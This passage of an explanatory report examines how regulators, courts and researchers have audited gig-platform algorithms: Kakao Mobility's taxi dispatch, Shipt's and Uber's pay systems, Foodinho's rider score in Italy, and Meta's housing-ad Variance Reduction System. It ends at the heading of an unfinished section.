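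The court and the regulator disagree more about how to characterise the acceptance rule than about what the software did, so access to more code would not settle the disagreement. Nobody disputes that the rule used acceptance rates or that franchise drivers had higher ones. The committee looked for a variable that identified the franchise and found none. The regulator considered it enough that Kakao knew the rule would favour its own drivers and had set the terms that made their rates higher. The court evidently gave more weight to the difference in what drivers do for passengers.

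The regulator appealed, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*. eToday's *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서* (2026) reported that the case was still before the Supreme Court at the end of November 2026. A corporate lawyer told eToday that the accusation had already badly damaged Kakao's reputation, whatever the courts decide.

In the nearest precedent, the regulator fined the search company Naver for altering its shopping search to favour sellers on Naver's own marketplace. The Seoul High Court upheld that decision in December 2022. In a judgment of 16 October 2025 that doesn't name the company but matches this case, the Supreme Court (대법원 (2025)) overturned the High Court's ruling and sent the case back to it.

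Kakao is also contesting a separate fine for blocking calls to taxis from rival franchises. The regulator cut that fine from 72.4 billion won to 15.1 billion after another authority found that the company had inflated its sales, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse Kakao Mobility Fine Reduced*. That dispute is about rival drivers' access to the app, so its outcome won't show whether the acceptance rule was fair.

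Drivers are now trying to get information through collective bargaining. In September 2026 a national federation of taxi unions asked Kakao Mobility to negotiate, with disclosure of the dispatch algorithm among its demands, according to NewsTomato's *카카오모빌리티 노동위 진정* (2026). The federation relies on a law in force since March 2026, under which a company can count as an employer if it effectively controls working conditions, even without an employment contract. Kakao wants the courts to decide first whether the law applies to a taxi app.

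## Shipt and Uber: workers pool their pay records

Workers lack the legal power that let the Korean regulator demand Kakao's records, but each of them has some of the outcome data, because an app has to show people what they earned. Pooled records from a few hundred workers can show how a new algorithm treats different people, which a dozen interviews, like those reporters held with riders in China, cannot. Researchers call this method data donation and have used it to test two new pay algorithms, Shipt's in the United States and Uber's in Britain.

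### A formula to compare with

Shipt is a grocery delivery company that Target bought in 2017. Its workers, known as shoppers, collect goods in a store and deliver them. Before 2020 they could calculate their own pay, which was $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. In spring 2020 Shipt began testing a new algorithm that workers called V2. The company said V2 factored in the order's value, the miles driven and the time needed in the store. It also said V2 would be fairer and match pay more closely to effort. According to *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022), shoppers could not verify these claims because the calculation was complex and opaque.

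Shoppers began saving screenshots of their pay and copying the figures into spreadsheets, as the workers' organization Coworker.org recounts in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. Willy Solis, a shopper in Texas, was one of the organizers. Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, automated the copying. Shoppers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and text-recognition software read each order's date, value, pay and tip. In return, shoppers could get a text with their average pay and what the old formula would have paid them.

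By October 2020, 201 shoppers had sent in 5,684 orders. The software sometimes dropped a digit, turning $16 into $6, so Calacci and Pentland kept only orders whose pay and tip added up to the total. They also removed very large orders and shoppers who had sent fewer than ten. That left 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers.

The app didn't show which algorithm had set the pay for an order, so Calacci and Pentland calculated what the old formula would have paid and treated any order with a different amount as a V2 order. For example, one shopper received $14.00 for delivering goods worth $187.55. The old formula gives $5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07, so this was a V2 order, and it paid $5.07 less. Calacci and Pentland identified 3,119 V2 orders this way.

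This is better than comparing average pay before and after a change, because both amounts are for the same order, so neither the season nor the pandemic's effect on demand for groceries can explain the difference. Reading errors could still bias the result. If the software dropped a digit and the check missed it, the method would count an order paid under the old formula as a V2 order with a large pay cut. The comparison also leaves out any effect V2 had on how many orders shoppers received or which ones they accepted.

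### Higher average pay, but a cut for two in five

V2 paid 57 cents more per order, on average, than the old formula would have. But 41% of the shoppers earned less under V2, and half of those earned at least 10% less. The same shoppers tended to lose every week, so a few unlucky orders don't explain the losses.

A new formula can leave average pay unchanged while most workers earn less. Suppose a company replaces Shipt's old formula with a flat 25 cents per minute of work, and five shoppers each complete one order.

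| Shopper | Value of goods | Minutes of work | Old pay | New pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | 40 | $11.00 | $10.00 | −$1.00 |
| B | $100 | 44 | $12.50 | $11.00 | −$1.50 |
| C | $120 | 48 | $14.00 | $12.00 | −$2.00 |
| D | $140 | 52 | $15.50 | $13.00 | −$2.50 |
| E | $40 | 60 | $8.00 | $15.00 | +$7.00 |
| Average | $96 | 48.8 | $12.20 | $12.20 | $0.00 |

Four of the five shoppers lose pay. Yet the invented company could truthfully say that pay now reflects effort, since shopper E did the most work and used to earn the least. Pay cuts for many shoppers therefore don't disprove Shipt's claim about effort. To test it, Calacci and Pentland would have needed the miles and the time in the store for each order, which they didn't have. Their audit does show that V2 didn't raise everyone's pay.

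Calacci and Pentland suggest that something about V2 "punished certain shoppers over others". The steady losses are consistent with that, but they could also have occurred because some shoppers regularly fill expensive orders at a store close to the customers. The researchers found no pattern by state, but states are too large to reveal a difference of that kind.

Shipt told The Verge (2020) that the first published results were not accurate and that it regularly reviewed its own data on shoppers. The company has data on the value and pay of every order, so it could run the same comparison for its whole workforce of about 200,000.

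The 140 shoppers were volunteers recruited as part of a campaign. Coworker.org's invitation, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, said that V2 "often pays workers much less" than the old formula. That probably attracted shoppers who had lost money, so their true share may have been below 41%. But average pay in the sample rose, and it would probably have fallen if aggrieved shoppers had dominated. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

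The researchers kept collecting data, and the share of shoppers earning less under V2 rose to 60% after 7 October 2020, according to Gizmodo. They speculated that Shipt might be slowly lowering pay. News of the audit may also have attracted more shoppers who had lost money. Following the same shoppers from September into the winter would have helped tell these explanations apart.

### Requesting the files from Uber

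Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently from trip to trip, and Uber does not disclose all the factors behind them. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the company said variable commissions would match the supply of drivers more closely to demand. An Uber spokesman also said the company's share of fares had been stable for many years.

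Drivers could not check this themselves because Uber had removed passengers' fares from the weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used data protection law to get around these restrictions. People in Britain and the EU can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them by making a subject access request. Drivers authorized Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, to make the requests for them. Getting the data often required complaints to regulators and legal help.

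A typical response contained 40 to 45 files. After removing names and other identifying details, the researchers had the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers helped choose what to measure, and 15 attended a workshop to discuss early charts.

Uber's files hold much more than a screenshot can, including passengers' fares, but Uber decides what goes into them. For a year from February 2022, the "original fare" field apparently did not show what the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues checked the field's meaning with drivers and had to leave that year out of their analysis of Uber's share. The files also had no common trip number, so the researchers used timestamps to match payments to trips.

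### Which hours count

Uber and the British courts define a driver's working time differently. Uber counts the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying them. An employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance.

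| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of available time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from about 60% to 53%. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between jobs, and a small part from lower pay while working.

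Dynamic pricing could have lengthened the waits, for example if higher fares put passengers off. But drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. They have good evidence that these drivers' hourly pay fell, but much weaker evidence that the new algorithm caused it.

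The researchers compared individual drivers' earnings in the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began, using the 114 drivers with records throughout both years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour under dynamic pricing and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per available hour. The paper calls this £1.45 drop larger than the whole sample's, although that was £3.14. The most likely explanation is that the smaller group's figures are not adjusted for inflation.

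Drivers who earned the same or more after the change had previously earned similar amounts to those who earned less. A gap then opened between the two groups, and it narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Both groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience. Those who earned the same or more tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered.

### Uber's share of the fare

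Uber's claim about its share of fares is partly true. Its average share was still 25% after the change, but its median share had risen to 29%, and only 46% of drivers still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare. Uber took over half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the commission had risen from about 25% to 29%, which is true of the median but not of the average.

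Uber can also keep more money while its average percentage cut stays the same. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two rates is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 out of £50, or 34%. Under the old fixed 25% rate, it would have kept £12.50. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of more expensive trips.

They also found that Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. The paper does not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which was high in Britain between the two periods, so the real increase may be considerably smaller.

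Part of the disagreement is about how to define Uber's cut. Uber subtracts passenger discounts from its share, but Binns and colleagues do not. If a trip's full price is £20, the passenger gets £4 off and the driver receives £13, Uber's cut is £7 by their method and £3 by Uber's. Uber's figure is closer to what the company keeps, but the one from Binns and colleagues is more useful for comparing a driver's pay with a fixed share of the full price.

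### Uber's reply

Uber said it did not recognize the study's figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said its British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that every driver receives a weekly summary showing how much of the fares went to Uber.

The £1 billion is consistent with the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls. If drivers are available for 10% more hours and earn 5% less per hour, their total earnings rise 4.5%. To rebut the finding, Uber would need to publish how many hours drivers were logged in and waiting, which it must know.

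The weekly summary is an improvement, but Uber began showing its share there only around the start of 2025, after the period the study covers. It gives an average for the week rather than a figure for each trip, so drivers can't use it to see whether Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips.

Workers' advocates have also used weak figures. TaxiPoint reports that Worker Info Exchange put British drivers' losses at $1.6 billion for the year to March 2025. The organization assumed that Uber's commission had risen from 20% to 30%, as it did worldwide, but its own study with Binns and colleagues found that the commission in Britain averaged 25% both before and after the change.

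### Repeating the test

Anyone repeating this kind of audit should first choose how to measure pay, since pay per order, per available hour and per hour of driving can lead to different conclusions. A union or campaign group can then recruit volunteers quickly, but many will have a grievance. It is better to send a neutral invitation to everyone in a defined group, such as all drivers who use one airport, and to record how many decline.

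Volunteers should send their complete records for at least a year before the change, not just the weeks they remember as bad. The researchers then remove duplicates, check that the parts of each payment add up, and compare a sample of records with drivers' own receipts or bank statements. They should repeat this comparison for each year, because the meaning of a field can change even when its name stays the same.

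If the old pay formula is public, the best method is Calacci and Pentland's, which applies that formula to each new order and compares the result with actual pay. Otherwise, researchers can compare each worker's pay with what they earned in the same months a year earlier, which removes most of the seasonal effect. They should report the median change and the share of workers who lost pay, as well as the average change.

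Separating the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand requires a comparison group. The 114 Uber drivers' hourly pay fell by about 8%. If drivers for a rival app had lost 5% over the same months, only the remaining three percentage points could reasonably be attributed to dynamic pricing. Uber drivers outside London might also have served as a comparison group for a few months in 2023, but Uber has not published when each region switched.

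Correcting for who volunteers is harder. In the Uber study, 58% of drivers were under 40, compared with 32% of all licensed private-hire drivers in London, according to the city's transport authority. Researchers could adjust for this by counting each younger driver as 0.55 of a driver and each older one as 1.62. But the London figures include drivers for other firms. An earlier study, with a co-author employed by Uber, found that 52% of Uber's drivers were under 40. Using that figure would make the correction much smaller.

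No such adjustment corrects for aggrieved drivers being more likely to volunteer, but researchers can calculate how strong that effect would have to be to explain the result. If only half of all Uber drivers had lost money, a sample of 93 losers and 21 winners would mean that losers were more than four times as likely as winners to volunteer. That is possible in a group recruited through a campaigning organization, so the 82% who lost in this sample is not a reliable estimate for Uber's 100,000 British drivers. The sample may also understate the share who lost, because it includes nobody who gave up driving when pay fell.

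Public data would avoid some of these problems. Binns and colleagues cite trip records that New York and Chicago release, and a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare before they accept a ride.

### From pay to objective

Pay records can sometimes help date a change in an algorithm. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its distance and the time of day. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. It looks like a new pay rule was introduced in 2023 and stayed in place.

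The other results fit this account less well. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns of pay, these models should have failed too. Changes in Uber's files, such as the one to the fare field, may explain some of the collapse.

Even perfect pay records would not reveal the algorithm's objective. Uber could be maximizing profit by taking more from expensive trips. It could also be using that money to complete as many trips as possible, by subsidizing cheap ones that no driver would otherwise accept. Uber does lose money on some trips, but a company seeking long-run profit might accept such losses too. Shipt's results are similarly ambiguous, since V2 may have paid for effort or just paid more for orders that shoppers tended to refuse.

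Binns and colleagues also quote Uber's chief executive, who told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and that this involved drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. This suggests that Uber was tailoring offers to individual drivers, but it does not show whether the "right" price is the lowest one a driver will accept.

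### The claim in Amsterdam

A court may be able to find out more. Worker Info Exchange International sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The group has since brought a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in seven European countries, alleging that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that break data protection law. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

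Oxera, an economics consultancy commissioned by the claimant, estimated that affected drivers in Britain had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and £3.44 an hour after inflation, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. For the Netherlands it estimated €7,500 a year since 2022. The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 that Binns and colleagues found, but the two have different starting dates. The claimant says Uber moved away from paying by time and distance in 2020 and introduced variable commissions in 2022, while Binns and colleagues studied the change of February 2023.

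WIE International calls Oxera's estimate provisional in its writ. The litigation funder Innsworth is paying for the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*. The claim's backers therefore have a financial interest in a large estimate, so Oxera's method will need the same scrutiny as Uber's figures.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's regulator. The decision concerned the deactivation of drivers' accounts, not their pay, and Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

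An earlier ruling may be more useful for finding out how Uber sets pay. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that a company cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Six months later a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

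## Foodinho in Italy: a regulator orders changes and returns

Workers' pay records show what an app paid them, but not how it decided who could work. Italian officials entered the office of Foodinho, the Italian arm of the Spanish delivery app Glovo, to look at the software that made those decisions. They ordered changes and later went back.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, inspected Foodinho on 16 and 17 July 2019. According to its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), inspectors viewed the live systems through staff accounts and saw a map that updated each rider's position about every 15 seconds, a spreadsheet of riders' scores, and a setting that changed part of the score in a single city. Lying to the authority is a criminal offence, so the company's answers are stronger evidence than a press release.

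The software belonged to Foodinho's parent company in Barcelona. Foodinho could set some local parameters but could not change the algorithm that assigned orders.

### How the score shared out work

Riders book their shifts in hourly slots. Glovo gave each rider an "excellence score", and those with higher scores saw the calendar earlier. Foodinho kept some places in each slot for everyone, but didn't tell the authority how many.

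Efficiency made up 35% of the score in 2019. Riders lost efficiency points if they rejected an order or took more than 30 seconds to accept it. Ratings by customers, restaurants and shops made up another 20%, and the authority found that only negative ratings counted. It learned this from a document that Spain's data protection authority had obtained from the parent company.

For ratings by restaurants and shops, which made up 5% of the score, the document describes a calculation that appears to be:

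rating component = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of bad ratings in the last 50 orders)

On this reading, a rider loses one point out of 100 for one bad rating and the whole component for five. Good ratings on the other 45 orders would not restore any of the lost points.

EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects on people if a contract requires them, but those people must be able to reach a human, give their view and contest the result. Foodinho argued that its decisions were not fully automated, because staff set the parameters. The authority was right to reject this, because setting a weight at 35% does not involve looking at any rider's case. It also found no evidence that riders knew they could contest a decision.

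The inspectors learned less about Jarvis, the system that assigned orders. Foodinho listed the system's inputs, such as the rider's position, the pickup and delivery addresses and the vehicle type. The authority asked for a full explanation of how Jarvis worked and how it interacted with the score, but did not get one.

### What the authority ordered

On 10 June 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) described an order to change the algorithms so as to avoid discrimination. The text of the decision mostly requires safeguards and checks:

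- Within 60 days, Foodinho had to give riders a way to reach a human and contest automated decisions. It also had to correct its privacy notices, limit staff access to data and justify how long it kept each type.
- Within the same 60 days, it had to comply with the labour law on remote monitoring, which requires an agreement with unions or a permit from the labour inspectorate.
- It had 60 days to start checking whether its algorithms' results were accurate, and another 90 days to finish.
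- The same timetable applied to safeguards against discriminatory use of ratings. Foodinho had to repeat this check whenever it changed how ratings affected the score.

Foodinho also had to report back within 90 days. None of the orders set a weight for any part of the score, so whether the company changed those percentages does not show whether it complied.

A Milan court annulled the regulator's decision in April 2022. Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2023, and the regulator's decision became final because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court. The orders therefore had no force for about 17 months, although data protection law still applied.

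### The second investigation

On 1 October 2022 a Glovo rider, Sebastian Galassi, had a fatal road accident while making a delivery in Florence. Two days later the system sent his account a message saying Glovo had deactivated it for breaking the terms and conditions. Press reports of the message led the authority to open a new investigation (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, 2024).

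Foodinho blamed human error. An employee had closed the account by hand, to stop others from using it, but investigators found that the system automatically sent the same message after every change of status. A rider with an expired document would therefore also have received a message saying that the account was closed for a violation, with no mention that the rider could get it back.

A specialist unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, inspected Foodinho in December 2022 and in February and March 2023. By then the company was using a different score. The table compares the 2019 weights with those that applied to Galassi's account in Florence. Other cities had different weights.

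| What the score counted | 2019 | Florence, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Restaurants' and shops' ratings | 5% | None |
| Efficiency, including accepting orders | 35% | None |
| Failing to turn up for a booked slot | Within efficiency | 5% |

The direct penalty for refusing orders was gone. Italian law has banned platforms from reducing riders' work because they refuse jobs since November 2019. But the larger weight on orders delivered could partly offset the penalty's removal. If two riders each get 100 offers and only one refuses any, turning down 20, that rider delivers 20 fewer orders and may score lower on the component that now counts most.

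The combined weight of ratings rose from 20% to 33%, even though the authority had ordered safeguards against using them to discriminate. Foodinho said the score posed no risk of discrimination because it did not consider characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. The authority replied that customers' ratings can reflect how they perceive the rider. So ratings can act as a proxy for those characteristics, as acceptance rates did for franchise membership at Kakao.

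A rider's score depended on other riders' results as well as the weights, because the system rescaled each component to the range of results in the city. If the lowest customer rating in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.6 got 3 out of 5. If a rider with a rating of 3 then joined, the rider with 4.6 would rise to 4 out of 5 without doing anything differently. Foodinho told the authority in February 2024 that it intended to remove this rescaling.

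During the first case, Foodinho reported that it had restricted staff access to riders' data by city, and the authority took this into account when it set the fine. When investigators returned in December 2022, they saw that the live map could still show riders in any city in the world where Glovo operated. Foodinho denied that the platform showed data on riders abroad, but reported new restrictions in 2024. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists the data security rule among the provisions cited in the second decision. The authority had already found in 2021 that Foodinho had broken this rule.

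Foodinho's retention of location data had become worse. In 2019 it kept maps of riders' routes for about ten months, but by 2023 its limit for location data was ten years.

### Checking whether people made the decisions

The score still affected who could work. Foodinho said that riders freely chose their slots, but its own booking data showed that some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day. Riders with low scores could open the booking calendar only after others had taken those slots.

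To show that people supervised the system, Foodinho submitted an expert report that counted 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. This was weak evidence, as the 2024 decision explains, because the changes corrected scores and the capacity of slots, not the original calculation of scores, and were very few for a system that managed thousands of riders.

The experts also argued in their report that staff had enough time to review account closures. They counted 3,768 closures between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The company's database showed 6,369 for the whole year, or about 17 a day. Staff also had to deal with some of the 53,861 temporary blocks, which the system started automatically. The experts had therefore underestimated the workload on which their conclusion depended, though this doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the closures.

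An outsider could not have made this comparison, but inspectors who can enter a company's office can ask for the records behind a reassuring report and repeat the count.

### What the app revealed from outside

In July 2023 the authority received a report about the riders' app, Glovo Couriers. QuotidianoPiù (2024) attributes it to a group of computer experts.

Outside analysts can unpack an app's code to find components supplied by other companies, and they can run the app on a test phone while recording the data it sends and receives. They can do both without the company giving them access to its systems, but they learn nothing about calculations that happen only on the company's servers.

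Less than three weeks after receiving the report, inspectors returned to Foodinho and examined the app's connections. They confirmed that it sent riders' email addresses and phone numbers to Braze, a messaging company, and other data to two more firms. They also found that the app recorded riders' locations while running in the background. Until 22 August 2023, the app could do this even if the rider hadn't opened it, although Foodinho's privacy notice limited tracking to working hours.

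The inspectors also found a field called "rating", separate from the excellence score, in the data that the app exchanged with Glovo's servers. Foodinho's representatives at first didn't know what it meant, and the inspectors then recorded it as an input to the excellence score. The company later explained that the field was left over from an older version and that every rider now received the same value, 4.5. The inspectors sent a request to the server and got 4.5 back.

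The server also held a table of real ratings for Italian riders, calculated from users' feedback. Foodinho said it used such ratings only in countries where work was organized differently. The authority accepted that it did not use them in Italy, but still found that Glovo had no reason to process them. The returned value of 4.5 supports the company's account of the app, but the inspectors would have needed to trace every program that read the table to rule out another use.

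The outside report therefore drew attention to data flows that two earlier rounds of inspection had not focused on, but only inspectors could look up the stored values and demand an explanation. Neither the report nor the inspections revealed how heavily each factor was weighted in assigning orders. In December 2022 Foodinho listed five factors, including the battery level of the rider's phone. In July 2023 it also mentioned the cash a rider was carrying and orders already assigned from the same shop.

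### The second penalty

The authority fined Foodinho a further €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, according to The Record's *DeliveryHero subsidiary fined $5.2 million for tracking drivers’ geolocation*. That is less than €143 per rider. The authority also banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations* adds that the company had to stop sharing riders' location data.

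Some of the orders repeated those of 2021. Foodinho again had to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings and comply with the law on remote monitoring, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports.

Foodinho said it would not contest the orders and would pay a reduced fine, according to Centro Diritti Umani, a human rights centre at the University of Padua. If the discount was the same as the authority had offered in 2021, the company paid half, or €2.5 million. It also obtained 90 more days to comply because the changes were technically complex. Foodinho had committed to changing the system, but another inspection would be needed to confirm that it had done so.

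### Trade secrets and gaming

Since August 2022, Italian law has required companies to tell workers how the automated systems that manage them work, including their logic and main parameters. Foodinho produced no such notice until May 2023. The authority found that even the revised version of February 2024 left out the systems' accuracy and possible discriminatory effects.

Courts have limited companies' use of trade secrecy to withhold information, but have not ruled it out. In 2023 a Palermo court ordered Foodinho to give unions information about its automated systems, except for parts covered by industrial or commercial secrecy. Foodinho and the unions could therefore still dispute which parts are secret. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave Uber less room to withhold information on these grounds.

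In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The individual has a right to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, but not necessarily to the algorithm itself. The argument for secrecy is especially weak for the excellence score because the Italian authority has published weights from both versions.

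Platforms also worry that riders will game any rule they understand. At Foodinho, riders could cancel a slot without penalty until one minute before it began, so a rider who knew this could hold several slots and drop the unwanted ones at the last moment. Foodinho could prevent that by setting an earlier deadline instead of hiding the rule. Telling riders that orders delivered make up 45% of the score mainly encourages them to deliver more orders.

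Secrecy makes more sense for detecting fraud. Foodinho looked for software that booked slots on different days in less than a second. If it published the exact threshold, the makers of the software could add a short delay. A platform can keep the threshold secret and still tell riders that it bans automated booking and that they can appeal.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, appeared two days before the authority adopted its second decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its main rules on algorithms would help people check a changed score:

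| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 9) | Tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions and their relative importance; announce changes that affect working conditions in advance; give representatives fuller details, and authorities information on request |
| Evaluation (Article 10) | Assess the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with worker representatives involved |
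| Human review (Articles 10 and 11) | Have a person decide on suspensions and account closures; explain decisions and answer requests for review within two weeks |
| Expert help (Article 13) | Pay proportionate costs of an expert chosen by the workers' representatives, if it has more than 250 platform workers in the country |

Italy's existing law covers part of this, but in May 2023 Italy narrowed its duty to "fully" automated systems. The directive also covers systems that support a decision, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee confirm what the software recommends. A 2021 Spanish law lets works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, see the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

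Advance notice of changes would give representatives a dated record to compare against, which outsiders lacked when Foodinho replaced its 2019 score. Knowing the relative importance of each parameter would still not be enough to predict a rider's place in the queue if the platform rescaled scores by city. An expert would also need the range of results in each city and a sample of riders' scores calculated under both the old and new rules.

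## Meta's housing advertisements: a court settlement with measurable targets

A US court settlement of June 2022 set numerical targets for how evenly Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows housing ads to men and women and to people of different races. Italy's data protection authority set no such targets when it ordered Foodinho to prevent discrimination. An outside reviewer checked Meta's results every four months, and in summer 2024 Meta was beating every target. Researchers then tested Meta's system and found that it also made ads reach fewer people.

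### From targeting to delivery

Nearly six years before the court settlement, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from their audiences. In 2019 the company settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and limited the targeting options for housing ads. It also modified a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Outside researchers found that the modified tool was still biased, as Imana, Shen and colleagues recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

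Limits on targeting can't ensure that ads reach different groups evenly, because Meta's software selects which eligible people see each ad. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how an ad is distributed among groups, even when the advertiser hasn't targeted any group.

The U.S. government sued Meta on 21 June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the suit alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by characteristics that housing law protects, and that its algorithms treated groups differently in practice. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads on 9 January 2023.

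### How the system works

The VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw. Suppose 100 men and 100 women fit the targeting, and each man saw 300 ads that month while each woman saw 200. Men then make up 60% of the eligible audience, so an ad counts as perfectly even if men account for 60% of its views.

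The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience who has seen the ad at least once. Once the ad has run for a while, the system calculates what share of its impressions went to each group. An impression is one appearance of the ad on someone's screen. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other.

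To close the gap, the VRS intervenes in the auction that Meta holds each time it can show someone an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. For example, an advertiser might bid 10 for an ad for a flat that has a quality score of 0.10. If Meta predicts a 3% chance that Anna will click and a 2% chance that Ben will, the ad scores 0.40 for Anna and 0.30 for Ben. If the best rival ad scores 0.35 for both, only Anna sees the ad for the flat. When such predictions differ between men and women in general, the audience becomes skewed even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

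The VRS can remove the difference between Anna and Ben by multiplying the bid for either of them by a weight. A weight of 1.3 for Ben raises his score to 0.36, so he sees the ad too. A weight of 0.8 for Anna instead lowers her score to 0.34, so neither of them sees it.

A machine-learning module chooses whether to adjust up or down, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person. It does not receive the person's sex or race. Meta has disclosed little else about the module, and advertisers never learn what multiplier their ads received.

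### Estimating race without recording it

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with census data on where they live:

probability of a group ∝ (group's share of people with the surname) × (share of the group's members who live in the area)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 0.01% of the country's White population and 0.03% of its Black population. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives a White-to-Black ratio of 1 to 2, so a person with that surname in that area has a 67% chance of being Black. Meta assigns people to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with that surname in that area as Black, including the third who are White.

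Meta uses these estimates only in totals. It adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race. Meta also measures the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users and doesn't store the full list. These measures protect users but prevent a later inspector from rebuilding the figures person by person.

### Targets and results

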